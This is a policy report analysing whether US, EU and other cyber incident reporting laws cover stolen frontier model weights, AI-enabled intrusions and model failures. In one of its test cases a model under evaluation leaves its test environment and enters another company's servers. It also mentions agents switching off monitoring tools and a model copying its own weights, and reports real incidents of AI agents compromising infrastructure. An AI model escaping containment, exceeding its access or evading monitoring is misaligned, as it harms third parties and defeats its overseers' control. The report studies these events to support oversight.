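# Do existing cyber incident reporting laws cover frontier AI incidents and the theft of model weights?

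## What a reporting mandate requires, and the three events to test it on

A cyber incident reporting law requires an organisation to tell a public authority, and sometimes its customers or investors, about certain attacks on its computer systems. Governments wrote most of these laws to deal with familiar problems such as the theft of customer records and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a rule proposed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counted more than three dozen federal requirements in force in the United States, as well as a data breach law in every state. CISA is the federal body that would receive reports under the new rule.

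Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can suffer the same cyberattacks as other companies. They can also be involved in three kinds of event that most of these laws predate. A thief may copy the model, a criminal may use it to break into somebody else's systems, or the model may do something dangerous that nobody told it to do. Whether existing laws cover these events depends on their wording, which depends a good deal on why the drafters wanted reports.

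The question became pressing in 2026. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. Lawmakers in Washington have debated stronger controls ever since (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), and Herbosch (2026) covers the European debate in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. By October, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). That month a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned an official to design a way for them to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In December,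 as AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure grew more pervasive, Eddy (2026) reported new defensive guidance in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. CISA's own reporting rule had been in draft for more than two years, but in September Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that it "may finally be taking shape".

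### What governments want reports for

CISA's draft would implement the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), and it is unusually explicit about how reports would be used. The most urgent use is warning others. If a water company reports how an intruder got in, the agency can alert organisations that run the same faulty software before the intruder reaches them. The government can also offer the victim staff and technical help, and investigators can pursue the attacker. CISA also cites Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told a Senate committee after the compromise of SolarWinds' network software that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots". Over time, a large body of reports shows which methods attackers favour and which defences fail, which no single victim can see.

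CISA concluded from these aims that it needs many reports, quickly. Companies had objected that too many reports would obscure the important ones. The agency answered that technology can help sort a large volume, and that it worried more about receiving too few reports than too many. It still did not demand everything the statute would allow, because reporting costs money. The estimated cost to industry and government was $2.6 billion over eleven years, in which CISA expected about 210,000 reports.

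Many reporting laws have different aims. Data breach laws protect people whose records leak, and securities rules protect investors. CISA observes that a law's aim tends to shape its other requirements. Laws about national or economic security have shorter deadlines and almost always require reports to go to a federal department, while privacy laws often require them to go to the person affected. A letter to every customer is a sensible response to leaked card numbers but would do very little about a leaked model.

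Reports also help a regulator hold firms to account. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and classes reporting requirements with audits as ways to check whether a firm meets the security standards that apply to it. Using reports this way can conflict with using them to learn from incidents. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. To address this, CIRCIA gives the reporter some protection from liability and exempts the report from public disclosure.

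*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives similar reasons for reporting AI incidents: continuous learning, a smaller information gap between government and industry, and coordinated efforts to limit harm. That gap can be very wide in frontier AI, where the developer may be the only party that knows an unreleased model exists. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, though its disclosure of commercial interests does not list incident sharing among the recommendations that would expand their market.

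Agreement that AI incidents should be reported has not settled what the reports should contain. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main reporting frameworks and find no consensus on what an AI incident report is for. It might explain the cause of a failure, only flag an event for somebody else to investigate, or supply one data point in a search for patterns. A report good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

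### How a mandate works, and five questions about coverage

Reporting mandates have much the same parts, whatever their aim. Each one names the organisations it binds, called covered entities, defines an event, sets a level of seriousness, fixes a deadline, and specifies who receives the report and what goes in it. Most of the other provisions support these. Under CIRCIA, for instance, a covered entity must preserve its records and update its first report as it learns more, and CISA can subpoena an entity that fails to report. Whether a mandate covers a given event therefore depends on five questions.

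1. Does the law bind this organisation?
2. Is the event of the kind that the law defines?
3. Does the event reach the reporting threshold?
4. Has the clock started, given what the organisation knows?
5. Would the report reach someone able to act, with the facts that matter?

An organisation owes no report, or none yet, if the answer to any of the first four questions is no. If only the fifth answer is no, the organisation must report, but the report has no effect.

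Outside the data breach laws, most US reporting requirements apply to a particular industry, such as banking, or to organisations that share a feature, such as a stock of dangerous chemicals. A frontier developer might come under a law because it has public shareholders, holds personal data, or trains large models. Each of these laws has its own definition of a reportable event. One event can also involve several organisations, only some of which the law covers.

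Cyber laws usually define the events they cover by three properties of data: confidentiality (it stays secret), integrity (it stays unaltered) and availability (people can still use it). A thief who reads a customer file breaches confidentiality, one who changes a payroll breaches integrity, and ransomware destroys availability. CISA applied these properties to AI in a 2024 exercise with more than 50 experts. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems and information connected with it, and that are serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. The requirement of disruption may exclude some thefts, because someone can copy a system's contents without disturbing its behaviour.

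All three properties describe harm done to a computer system. In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published a set of voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with a definition based on what an AI agent does. It describes a "control incident" (the full term adds "super intelligence", the administration's name for advanced AI), in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any attacker instructed, and those actions compromise the limits the operator had set. According to Hoefer, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

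The reporting threshold is separate from the kind of event a law covers. It may be based on injuries, money, hours of disruption or stolen records, and it determines whether a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm a law names but did not, must be reported. Sidhu and colleagues find that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harms, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, limits an incident to harm that has occurred. Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss, since problems that look trivial individually may be severe in aggregate. The obvious objection is the burden on the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them. The nonbinding October guidance covers near misses, defining them separately and setting up channels for sharing them.

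Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company notices an incident and reaches a conclusion about it, rather than from the incident itself. CIRCIA gives an organisation 72 hours from when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, and CISA accepts that forming this belief may take some preliminary analysis. US securities rules, as Merken and Scarcella explain, give a public company four business days after it determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors. Detection can come long after the event. In July 2026 a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, by Hoefer's account. The notice was fairly prompt measured from detection, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A rule that counts from detection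 gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring, and monitoring of AI services is far from complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The fifth question goes beyond legal coverage. A report about a stolen model might be urgent for an intelligence agency and of no use to a consumer protection office. What the report contains matters as much as who receives it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent had. Without the logs, an official could learn that a model entered a server but not whether somebody told it to.

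### Model weights and why their theft is quiet

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and hold the result of nearly everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without assembling the data, training compute and research needed to rebuild it. They need only computers, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND adds that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

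A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can watch how customers use it, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model, but they can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. A bank can cancel a stolen card and a company can change a stolen password, but a developer has no way to disable stolen weights, because they are the working model itself. Police who seized one disk would have no way to know how many other copies existed. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had "irreversibly leaked".

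Exfiltration is the security term for copying data out of a system without permission, whether by an outsider, an employee or the model itself. The original stays in place and the developer's servers keep answering customers as before, so the theft can destroy confidentiality completely without affecting integrity or availability. The only physical trace is the large volume of data leaving the network. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, but that helps only a developer that watches this traffic.

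### Three test cases

This report applies the five questions to three invented events, whose facts stay the same for every law. The events follow a distinction in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting, between attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Researchers do not always study the two together. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim count events that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment as incidents, but deliberately leave out security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system.

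**Case A.** An outsider breaks into a frontier developer's network and copies all the weights of an unreleased model. Nothing stops working. The outsider takes no personal data, and nobody is hurt.

The threshold is hardest to apply in Case A. The loss of secrecy is total, but the theft injures no one, disrupts no service and exposes no personal records, so a threshold that counts those harms would not be met. One based on financial loss might be, since the weights may be the company's most valuable asset. The result also depends heavily on whether a law treats the theft as a harm in itself or as a near miss, with harm coming only when someone uses the copy.

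**Case B.** A criminal uses a commercial model to break into a company that supplies hospitals. The model's developer sees the misuse in its logs.

This is an AI-enabled intrusion, in which a person directs the break-in and the model does a significant part of the work. The supplier may find out that someone got in without learning that an AI model helped. The developer can see which account sent the requests, and perhaps which other targets that account tried, but nobody has attacked the developer, and its service ran normally. So the first question needs an answer for each company. The answer to the fifth depends on which company reports, because the supplier can describe the weakness that let the criminal in, while the developer can describe the method and may be able to name the next victim.

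**Case C.** A model under internal evaluation leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers. The damage is small.

This is a model failure because nobody instructed the model to do it. To the company that owns the servers, it looks like any other intrusion, and the company may be unable to identify the source. The developer knows the source or can find it in its logs, but its own systems were not broken into. The first report would therefore come from a different company depending on whether the law requires reports only from victims or from developers, and the timing could differ by weeks. The event also raises the near-miss problem again, because the damage is small but the same behaviour on a more important server might have done serious harm.

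The models in cases A and C have no customers. Developers often use such models for their own coding and research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. In both cases, it matters whether a law's duties apply to a product on the market, to the company that built the model, or to the computers that run it.

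## What United States cyber law says

A US developer whose model weights were stolen would have to check several laws. CIRCIA has by far the widest reach, and its wording comes closest to describing the theft of a model, but it does not yet bind any private company.

### CIRCIA is still waiting for its final rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 but left the main definitions to CISA, so the duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published its draft in April 2024, then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The government set a new target of September. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). According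 to Fein and colleagues, a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could run until the end of December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may report voluntarily.

CISA had not released the final text by early October, when the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it was unclear how extensively the agency had changed its draft. There is some evidence from CISA's June 2026 town halls, where many participants wanted the rule to cover fewer companies and several said that its definition of a reportable incident would bring the agency too many low-value reports. CISA's officials asked them for specific wording but did not commit to any changes. Fein and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, conclude that the requirements are unlikely to change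 substantially.

In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). His remark suggests that the final rule will require fewer duplicate reports, rather than define an incident more narrowly. The April 2024 draft therefore remains the best guide to what CIRCIA will require, though any conclusion based on it is provisional.

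### Would CIRCIA bind an AI developer?

CIRCIA can apply only to an organisation in one of 16 "critical infrastructure" sectors. A 2013 presidential directive names the sectors, which include information technology, but does not define who belongs to them. For that, CISA relies on plans that industry and government wrote together, which define the sectors broadly. The food and agriculture plan includes more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments, and the commercial facilities plan includes casinos and zoos. The plans were due to be updated every four years, but by 2024 none had been, so they predate commercial language models. Even so, a company that sells software and online services to businesses across the country would struggle to argue that it is outside the information technology sector.

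Belonging to a sector is not enough. The organisation must also exceed the federal size limit for a small business in its industry, which depends on staff or annual revenue, or else meet one of the criteria that CISA wrote for particular sectors. An industry executive whom Poireault interviewed put the number of covered entities at about 316,000. In information technology, a company of any size would qualify if it did one of the following:

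- knowingly provided technology products or services to the federal government, or supported them;
- sold, licensed or maintained software with sensitive powers, such as privileged access to a computer or network;
- made, sold or integrated operational technology, meaning the systems that run physical equipment;
- performed functions in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers.

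The largest frontier developers would qualify on size alone. Most would probably also meet another criterion, by selling to federal agencies or by offering coding agents that run commands on a customer's machine. But the size limit has a weakness in this industry because it measures revenue or staff rather than the capability of a company's models. A young laboratory could use investors' money to train a frontier model while it had no sales and a few dozen employees. The law would then treat it as a small business, and if it had not released a product, it might meet none of the other criteria.

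Many town hall participants urged CISA to drop the size test altogether. This would matter for AI because every developer's coverage would then depend on the sector criteria. A developer that sold to federal agencies would remain a covered entity, but one that sold only a consumer chatbot might not.

If a developer qualifies, the reporting duty covers the whole company. Some commenters wanted CISA to limit reporting to incidents on critical systems, but CISA refused, partly because a company would then have to decide in advance which systems were critical. The duty therefore covers an unreleased model on an internal research cluster just as it covers one that serves millions of customers, which resolves the difficulty about internal deployment in cases A and C.

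### Case A: is quiet copying a substantial loss?

CISA's draft defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information on a computer system, or that jeopardises the system itself. A covered entity has to report the incident if it is a substantial cyber incident, which means that it leads to at least one of four results:

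- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the entity's systems or network;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information by way of a compromised cloud provider, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

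In case A the developer's operations continue as normal and nobody is in danger. Unless the thief came in through a supplier, the theft is reportable only as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

CISA explains that phrase in a way that favours reporting. It borrows a definition of confidentiality that expressly includes protecting proprietary information, so the stolen data need not be personal. A large data breach "or otherwise meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify. CISA's examples of incidents that companies would likely have to report include the intentional exfiltration of sensitive data, such as by downloading it to a flash drive or an online storage account. That example would cover both an employee who took the weights and an outsider who copied them over the network.

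Whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of the data and the impact and duration of the loss. Frontier weights are among the most sensitive data a company can hold, and they fill terabytes. A developer might still object that the theft has had no impact yet. CISA reads the statute as requiring actual harm, not just imminent risk. On that reading, the theft might not count as a substantial loss until somebody uses the weights.

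The draft lists loss of confidentiality as a harm in itself, so a developer does not have to show that the thief has run the stolen model, sold it or done anything else with it. CISA writes that someone who enters a system with stolen credentials has already caused such a loss, even before touching any data.

It remains somewhat uncertain whether a theft of model weights would have to be reported. None of CISA's examples mentions model weights, and the agency says that its examples are not formal rulings and that each case depends on its facts. A developer that lost part of a model, or an old one, could decide in good faith that the loss was not substantial. CISA adds that a data theft too small to report on its own could become reportable if a leak, or a credible threat of one, follows. That would help when a criminal posts the weights online, but not when an intelligence service steals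 them, since it has every reason to keep them secret.

There is no such doubt if the thief came in through a compromised cloud provider, which is a realistic possibility for developers that train on rented computers. Unauthorised access is then enough, however substantial the loss. CISA justifies this stricter treatment by citing the SolarWinds and Kaseya attacks, in which intruders used a single supplier to reach many of its customers. The developer would have to make this report. The cloud provider would have to file its own only if it was a covered entity and had itself suffered one of the listed results.

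The 72-hour reporting period might start before the developer knows that the weights have been stolen. CISA would typically treat an intruder's persistent access to a network as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and even brief access to certain high-value systems could qualify. A developer that found an intruder on its research network on Monday could therefore have to file a report by Thursday, and would have to supplement it promptly if it later discovered that the weights had been copied. If the developer paid the thief not to publish the weights, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours, even if the theft itself did not qualify as substantial.

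### Case B: the victim may have to report, the developer would not

Whether CIRCIA would cover the hospital supplier in case B depends on what it supplies. CISA's draft covers makers of 86 essential medicines and of all but the lowest-risk medical devices, whatever their size. It has no such criterion for health software companies. CISA reasoned that these firms mostly suffer data breaches, which other laws already require them to report. A large software supplier would still be covered because of its size, but a small one probably would not.

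If the supplier is a covered entity, the use of AI does not change its duty to report. CISA considered including an attack's novelty or sophistication in the test but decided against it, because one aim of the rule is to discover methods the agency does not yet know about. The duty depends on the result of the break-in. An intruder who stayed in the network or encrypted a core system would trigger a report, but one the supplier quickly detected and removed probably would not. A hospital might also have to report. CISA gives the example of a rural hospital that cannot operate because of a ransomware attack on its medical records company.

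The model's developer, however, would not have to report the incident. The draft rule applies to incidents that a covered entity itself "experienced", and nobody has jeopardised the developer's systems. The criminal used the service much as other customers do, but for a forbidden purpose. CISA explicitly says that a service provider need not report an incident merely because it harmed the provider's customers, so it would be strange to read the rule as requiring a report merely because strangers were harmed. The government could therefore receive a report from the supplier, who may not know that AI was involved, but not from the developer, who does know.

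Until CIRCIA takes effect, the supplier's duties are much narrower. CISA notes that federal health privacy rules generally concern personal health information and do not require reports of other cyber incidents. Medical device makers must report some problems caused by cyber incidents, but mainly where a device caused or could cause death or serious injury. A break-in that only let the criminal look around the supplier's network might fall under neither rule.

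### Case C: can a company's own agent cause an incident?

The event in case C can fall within the draft's definition even though no person attacked anyone. The draft defines a cyber incident as an "occurrence", not an attack, and a substantial incident can qualify whatever its cause. To the company that owns the servers, the entry was plainly unauthorised. CISA would require a report from a company that reasonably believes an incident may have happened without lawful authority, even if it does not yet know the cause or where the intruder came from.

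The case instead does not meet the threshold, because the damage is small and the owner of the servers has probably not suffered a substantial loss or a disruption. The outcome could change if the model kept its access for weeks or took administrative control of the network. As the facts stand, this is a near miss, and CISA concluded that the statute does not let it require reports of near misses.

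The developer is even less likely to have a duty to report, because the incident came from its agent but happened to another company. The law is harder to apply if the agent never leaves the developer's own network but reads files it had no permission to read, or switches off a monitoring tool. The developer owns the computers and chose to run the agent, so it is unclear whether this happened "without lawful authority".

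CISA's draft does not define that phrase, but its exclusions give some guidance. A company need not report an event that somebody causes in good faith in response to a specific request by the system's owner or operator. CISA's examples include a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a device and an authorised security test that goes wrong. A developer could argue that its agent resembles the contractor, because the developer asked the agent to do a task and the agent did it badly.

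An AI agent that leaves its test environment resembles an employee who exceeds his permissions. CISA says that a gap in access controls that gives an unauthorised employee administrative access to a system could be a substantial incident if the effects are serious enough. The access is unauthorised even though the employer hired that person and gave him an account. By the same reasoning, permission to run an agent inside a test environment is not permission for it to leave. The good-faith exclusion also refers to an act by "an entity", which CISA interprets elsewhere in the draft as a person or organisation with legal standing, not software. If the word has the same meaning in the exclusion, a model cannot act in good faith on anyone's behalf, and the developer would have to show that its staff had requested the specific thing that went wrong.

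On this reading, an agent that exceeds its limits can cause a cyber incident, but rarely one that the developer must report. The obvious exception is a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. The developer would then have lost the same thing as in case A, and the result would be the same even though no human stole the weights.

One of CISA's examples, however, could weaken the rule in practice. A cloud provider authorises a security test of its own systems, and the test accidentally takes a service offline, seriously disrupting the customers who depend on it. CISA says that neither the provider nor the customers would have to report, because the owner of the tested system had authorised the test. A developer might claim that its evaluation was the same kind of test, which would excuse both the developer and the company whose servers the model entered from reporting. The comparison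 is weak, because that company never agreed to any test. But the draft predates agents that leave their test environments, and only CISA can settle whether the example covers them.

### Listed companies: what investors need to know

Publicly traded companies already have a duty that could apply to case A. They use Form 8-K to announce major events between their regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required them to disclose any cybersecurity incident they determine to be material. The requirement has applied to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from the start, and to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026.

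The securities rules, much like CIRCIA, define a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Copying the weights qualifies, so whether the company must disclose it depends on whether it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, counts damage to a company's reputation, customer relationships and competitive position as well as direct costs.

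A company whose main assets are its models would usually struggle to argue that the theft of its newest one was immaterial. A rival with a copy could offer a similar service without paying to develop the model. The case for materiality is weaker at a conglomerate, where one unreleased model may be a small part of the business. It is also weaker if the thief is a foreign intelligence service that will never compete for customers. Item 1.05 protects only shareholders, and such a theft might cost them little even if it mattered greatly to national security.

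This deadline is looser than CIRCIA's because the four business days start only when the company determines that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects or likely effects on the company. It need not include technical detail that would hinder the company's response. The filing is public, so whoever stole the weights can read it.

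A company may delay disclosing an incident for up to 30 days if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a further 60. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign state is an obvious candidate for such a delay. The company has to explain the theft to the Justice Department to obtain one, so this provision could be the quickest way for security officials to learn of the theft, but only if the company asks for a delay.

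The developer is unlikely to have to file in cases B and C. In both, somebody or something acted through the developer's systems, but the definition also requires that the developer's own systems or information be in jeopardy. If the company that suffered the break-in had listed shares, it would have to file only if the incident was material to its investors, which is very unlikely in case C because the damage was small.

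The SEC began reconsidering its disclosure rules in 2026 but has not so far changed the requirements described above. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) invited comments until 13 April on how to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Regulation S-K sets out what companies must put in their filings. Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* lists a suggestion to simplify Item 106, which requires companies to describe their cybersecurity policies and governance each year. Item 1.05 contains the separate duty to announce an incident, but it takes its definition of an incident from Item 106. Later in the year, Merken and Scarcella described the four-day rule as current.

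### Defence contractors, other suppliers and federal agencies

A developer that works for the Defense Department may have a stricter duty. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information and to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. Its threshold is lower than CIRCIA's because it includes incidents whose effects are only potentially adverse. Its definition of a compromise also includes cases where somebody may have copied information to unauthorised media, which covers the quiet theft of a file about as clearly as anything in US law.

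The clause also covers only incidents that affect systems holding defence information, the information itself, or a contractor's ability to provide support the military has designated as critical. If a developer fine-tuned a model for the department and kept the weights on such a system, the developer would have to report their theft. In case A, the thief takes an unreleased model, which the developer may well keep on a commercial research network with no defence data. If so, the clause would not apply, even if the department hoped to buy that model.

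CIRCIA would close much of this gap. Under CISA's draft, any contractor that must report under the defence clause is a covered entity, whatever its size, and its CIRCIA duties extend to all its systems. A small laboratory with one such contract would therefore have to report the theft of a purely commercial model. Poireault counts 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors among the covered entities, more than in any other sector-based category. A contractor also risks more by not reporting, because CISA could refer it to the officials who decide whether it may keep doing business with the government.

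Other suppliers may soon face a similar reporting requirement. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reports that forthcoming rules will require federal contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information" to report breaches within 72 hours. That category covers government material that is sensitive but not secret. As under the defence clause, whether a frontier developer had to report stolen weights would probably depend on whether the weights were part of the government's information or sat on a system that held it.

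Federal agencies report incidents under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), and CISA's draft exempts them from reporting the same incident again under CIRCIA. FISMA would apply to case A only if the copy was stolen from an agency, for instance one that ran the model on its own servers. FISMA's definition of an incident has two branches. The first closely resembles CIRCIA's definition but includes imminent as well as actual jeopardy. The second covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, even if no data is lost and no service fails. If an agency's own AI agent ignored the limits in the agency's security policy, that would be an incident under the second branch, with no need to settle questions of confidentiality or lawful authority. Private companies have no equivalent duty under the cyber laws described here.

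### State breach laws: the wrong kind of data

State data breach laws apply to many companies that no federal rule covers. They require a business to notify affected people, and often a state official, when somebody obtains certain personal information without authority. That information is typically a name together with something that could be used for fraud, such as a Social Security or bank account number. Many states also cover medical information.

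Case A falls outside these laws because the thief took no personal records. One could argue that the weights contain such records, since language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including names and numbers. That argument would be hard to win because breach laws concern identifiable data about identifiable people, and a developer could not easily determine whose details a thief might extract from billions of weights, or whom to notify.

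The thief is more likely to take customer records along with the weights. The developer would then have to notify the customers, but only about their own records.

The same test applies to the other two cases. In case B, the supplier must notify people if the criminal obtained patient records or other protected details. In case C, the owner of the servers must notify people if the model obtained such details. In either case, the developer must notify people only if it owned the records or held them for someone else.

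### One theft at three developers

The differences are easiest to see by comparing three companies that suffer the theft in case A on the same day. On a Monday morning, each discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best unreleased model. The first company is private and sells only to businesses, the second is publicly traded, and the third is private but has a Defense Department contract.

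As of December 2026, these cyber laws do not require the private company to report the theft to anyone. The frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, which use their own definitions, may require it to. The company can also report voluntarily to CISA or the FBI, and might well want their help.

The listed company must decide whether the theft is material. If it decides on Wednesday that the theft is material, the filing is due the following Tuesday, and the public will learn of the theft eight days after the company did. If it decides the theft is immaterial, it files nothing under Item 1.05.

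The defence contractor's duty to report depends on where the weights were stored. If they were on a system that held defence information, the company must report to the department by Thursday morning. If they were on a separate commercial network, the contractor is in the same position as the private company.

CIRCIA would make these answers much more alike. If all three companies are covered entities and the final rule keeps the draft's definitions, each would have to report to CISA by Thursday morning. The listed company would also have to consider its public filing, and the contractor might have to file two reports on the same theft, because CISA's draft did not identify any existing requirement that would count as a substitute.

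| Law | Case A: stolen weights | Case B: AI-enabled intrusion | Case C: model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (draft, not in force) | Probably yes | Supplier: yes, if covered and the effects are substantial. Developer: no | Server owner: probably not, as the damage is small. Developer: no |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Yes, if the developer is listed and the theft is material | Supplier: only if listed and the break-in is material. Developer: no | Very unlikely for either company |
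| Defence contract clause | Only if the theft affects defence information, a system that holds it, or critical support | Supplier: on the same condition. Developer: no | Server owner: on the same condition. Developer: no |
| FISMA | Only if a federal agency held the stolen copy | No, as the victim is a private company | No, unless the servers belong to an agency or hold its data |
| State breach laws | No | Supplier: only if the criminal obtained personal records. Developer: no | Server owner: only if the model obtained personal records. Developer: no |

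## What cyber law says in Europe, Britain and Asia-Pacific

A private American developer that sells only to businesses does not yet have to tell any US cyber agency if somebody steals its best model. It may already have to report the theft in the European Union, where a 2024 regulation lists the theft of trade secrets among the incidents that some digital companies must report. Reporting duties also apply in China, India and Australia, while Britain's new law is still before Parliament. None of the laws in force mentions model weights.

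### Stolen trade secrets under the EU's NIS2 Directive

NIS2, adopted in 2022, is the EU's general cybersecurity law. It mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Each member state has to write it into national law. Under Article 23, as summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer in July 2026, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a "significant" incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

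The directive defines an incident much as US law does, but its threshold is lower than that of CISA's draft, because an incident is significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. A developer could not justify failing to report a theft of weights on the grounds that nobody had used them yet.

For eleven kinds of digital provider, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns this general test into a list. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, any of the following:

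- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the provider's annual turnover, whichever is lower;
- the exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets;
- a death, or considerable damage to somebody's health.

A break-in that looks malicious and could severely disrupt the provider's operations is also significant, and further triggers apply to particular kinds of provider.

The regulation takes its definition of a trade secret from a 2016 directive, which sets three conditions. People who work in the field must not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Unreleased frontier weights clearly meet the first two conditions. Under the third, a developer that guarded its weights carelessly could argue that they were never a trade secret and that it had nothing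 to report. Developers would rarely want to argue this, because admitting carelessness would weaken any lawsuit against the thief.

The financial trigger would probably apply anyway. The Commission counts staff overtime, legal advice, forensic work and lost revenue as direct losses, but not the cost of improving security afterwards. An investigation into the theft of a frontier model could easily cost more than €500,000, so the theft could meet the trigger without anyone having to value the weights.

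It is less clear whether the regulation binds the developer at all. Its list includes cloud computing, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, but not AI developers. The category most likely to cover them is cloud computing, which NIS2 defines as a digital service that gives on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. The directive's preamble counts software and applications among those resources. A developer that sells online access to its models fits this definition fairly well, because it handles many customers' requests on shared servers. The case is stronger if customers can also store files, run code or host their own fine-tuned models, because they are then buying computing as well as answers.

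If the developer qualifies as a cloud provider, the trade-secrets trigger covers an unreleased model too, because it applies to any trade secret the company holds. American ownership makes no difference, since a cloud provider from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state. A laboratory with no product would not be a cloud provider. It might fall under NIS2's separate category for organisations that mainly do applied research for commercial use, but only if it had an establishment in the EU. The directive's general test would then apply instead of the Commission's list.

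Many developers keep their weights on rented computers, and the cloud provider that owns those computers is certainly on the list. The trade-secrets trigger does not apply to the provider, because it covers only the reporting company's own secrets, and the weights belong to a customer. Another trigger might apply, because a cloud provider must report any apparently malicious action that compromises the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of" its service, however few customers it affects. The provider could argue that a customer's files are not that kind of data. If the thief logged in with a password stolen from the developer, the provider could also argue that nobody had compromised its service.

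The 24 hours start when the company has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. If a customer or journalist tips it off, the company must promptly start assessing the event. The regulation also requires monitoring, and according to its preamble, providers should be able to detect attacks from anomalous traffic into and out of their networks. Terabytes of weights leaving a research cluster would be anomalous traffic of this kind.

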